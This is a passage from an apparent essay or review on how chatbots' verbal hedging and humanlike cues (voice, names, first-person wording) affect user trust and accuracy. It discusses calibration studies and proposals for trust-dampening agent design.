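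Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and hedges 30% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Those hedges are about as well targeted as those based on the puzzle model's own uncertainty. In 100 answers, it hedges 3 wrong ones and 18 right ones, so a hedged answer is still right 86% of the time. If people reacted as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, an impersonal hedge would lower their accuracy on a hedged answer by about 8 points, and a first-person hedge would lower it by about 1 point.

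In Kim and colleagues' study, people in the first-person group were significantly more accurate overall than people who saw no hedges. Within that group, accuracy did not differ significantly between hedged and unhedged answers. Poelitz and colleagues say that the hedges did not improve accuracy, which is true only of the comparison within the group.

Developers may be able to make a model's wording better match its errors. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a training method by Eikema and colleagues that made hedging better calibrated. The experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested how such a match affects readers. In the main follow-up, the researchers varied the length and the expressed uncertainty of explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and 179 people judged them. According to the 2025 version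 of the paper, wording that reflected the model's internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

This is the pattern a good specific warning should produce, and it suggests that models have some useful information about their errors that their usual wording leaves out. The gain depends on how good that information is, and it was evidently good enough for exam and trivia questions but close to useless for the puzzle.

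### The case for less humanlike agents

Some designers would rather solve the problem by making agents seem less human. In *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration*, Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022) argue that agents should be able to lower a user's trust when the situation calls for it. They focus mainly on agents that help people buy things or manage money. They note that people trust agents more when they look or sound human, and that familiarity with an agent's voice can make people less critical of its recommendations. They cite research by Ng and colleagues in which a human-sounding name was enough to make people more willing to share personal banking details. If human cues raise trust without improving the advice, removing them should bring trust closer to what the agent deserves.

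Dubiel and colleagues propose letting users choose an openly synthetic voice and turn off recommendations they didn't ask for. An agent could also explain its default choices, send alternatives to a screen where users can compare them, or ask for a reason before it places a fourth fast-food order in a week. Dubiel and colleagues illustrate these suggestions with sample conversations but did not test them on users. The fast-food question also differs from a trust-dampening message because it casts doubt on the user's choice rather than the agent's ability to place the order.

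The best argument for chatbots that express doubt as humans do is that people already know how to interpret it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that people may find verbal uncertainty more intuitive than other forms because they express and interpret it every day. An agent without human cues would lose this advantage.

Dubiel and colleagues accept part of this. In one of their sample conversations, a user asks whether cheaper flights are available, and the agent shows that it is unsure by answering with an "em..." and drawn-out syllables. The agent in their other samples is also less machinelike than the argument suggests. It calls the user Tom, refers to itself as "I" and says that it understands.

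The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because designers can use human words for doubt without giving the agent a human face or voice. Kim and colleagues' "AI system A" had neither, and people still became more careful when it said "I'm not sure". A natural voice would be harder to justify, because Cohn and colleagues found that speech made answers seem more accurate, and this effect would extend to wrong answers that the agent states without hesitation.
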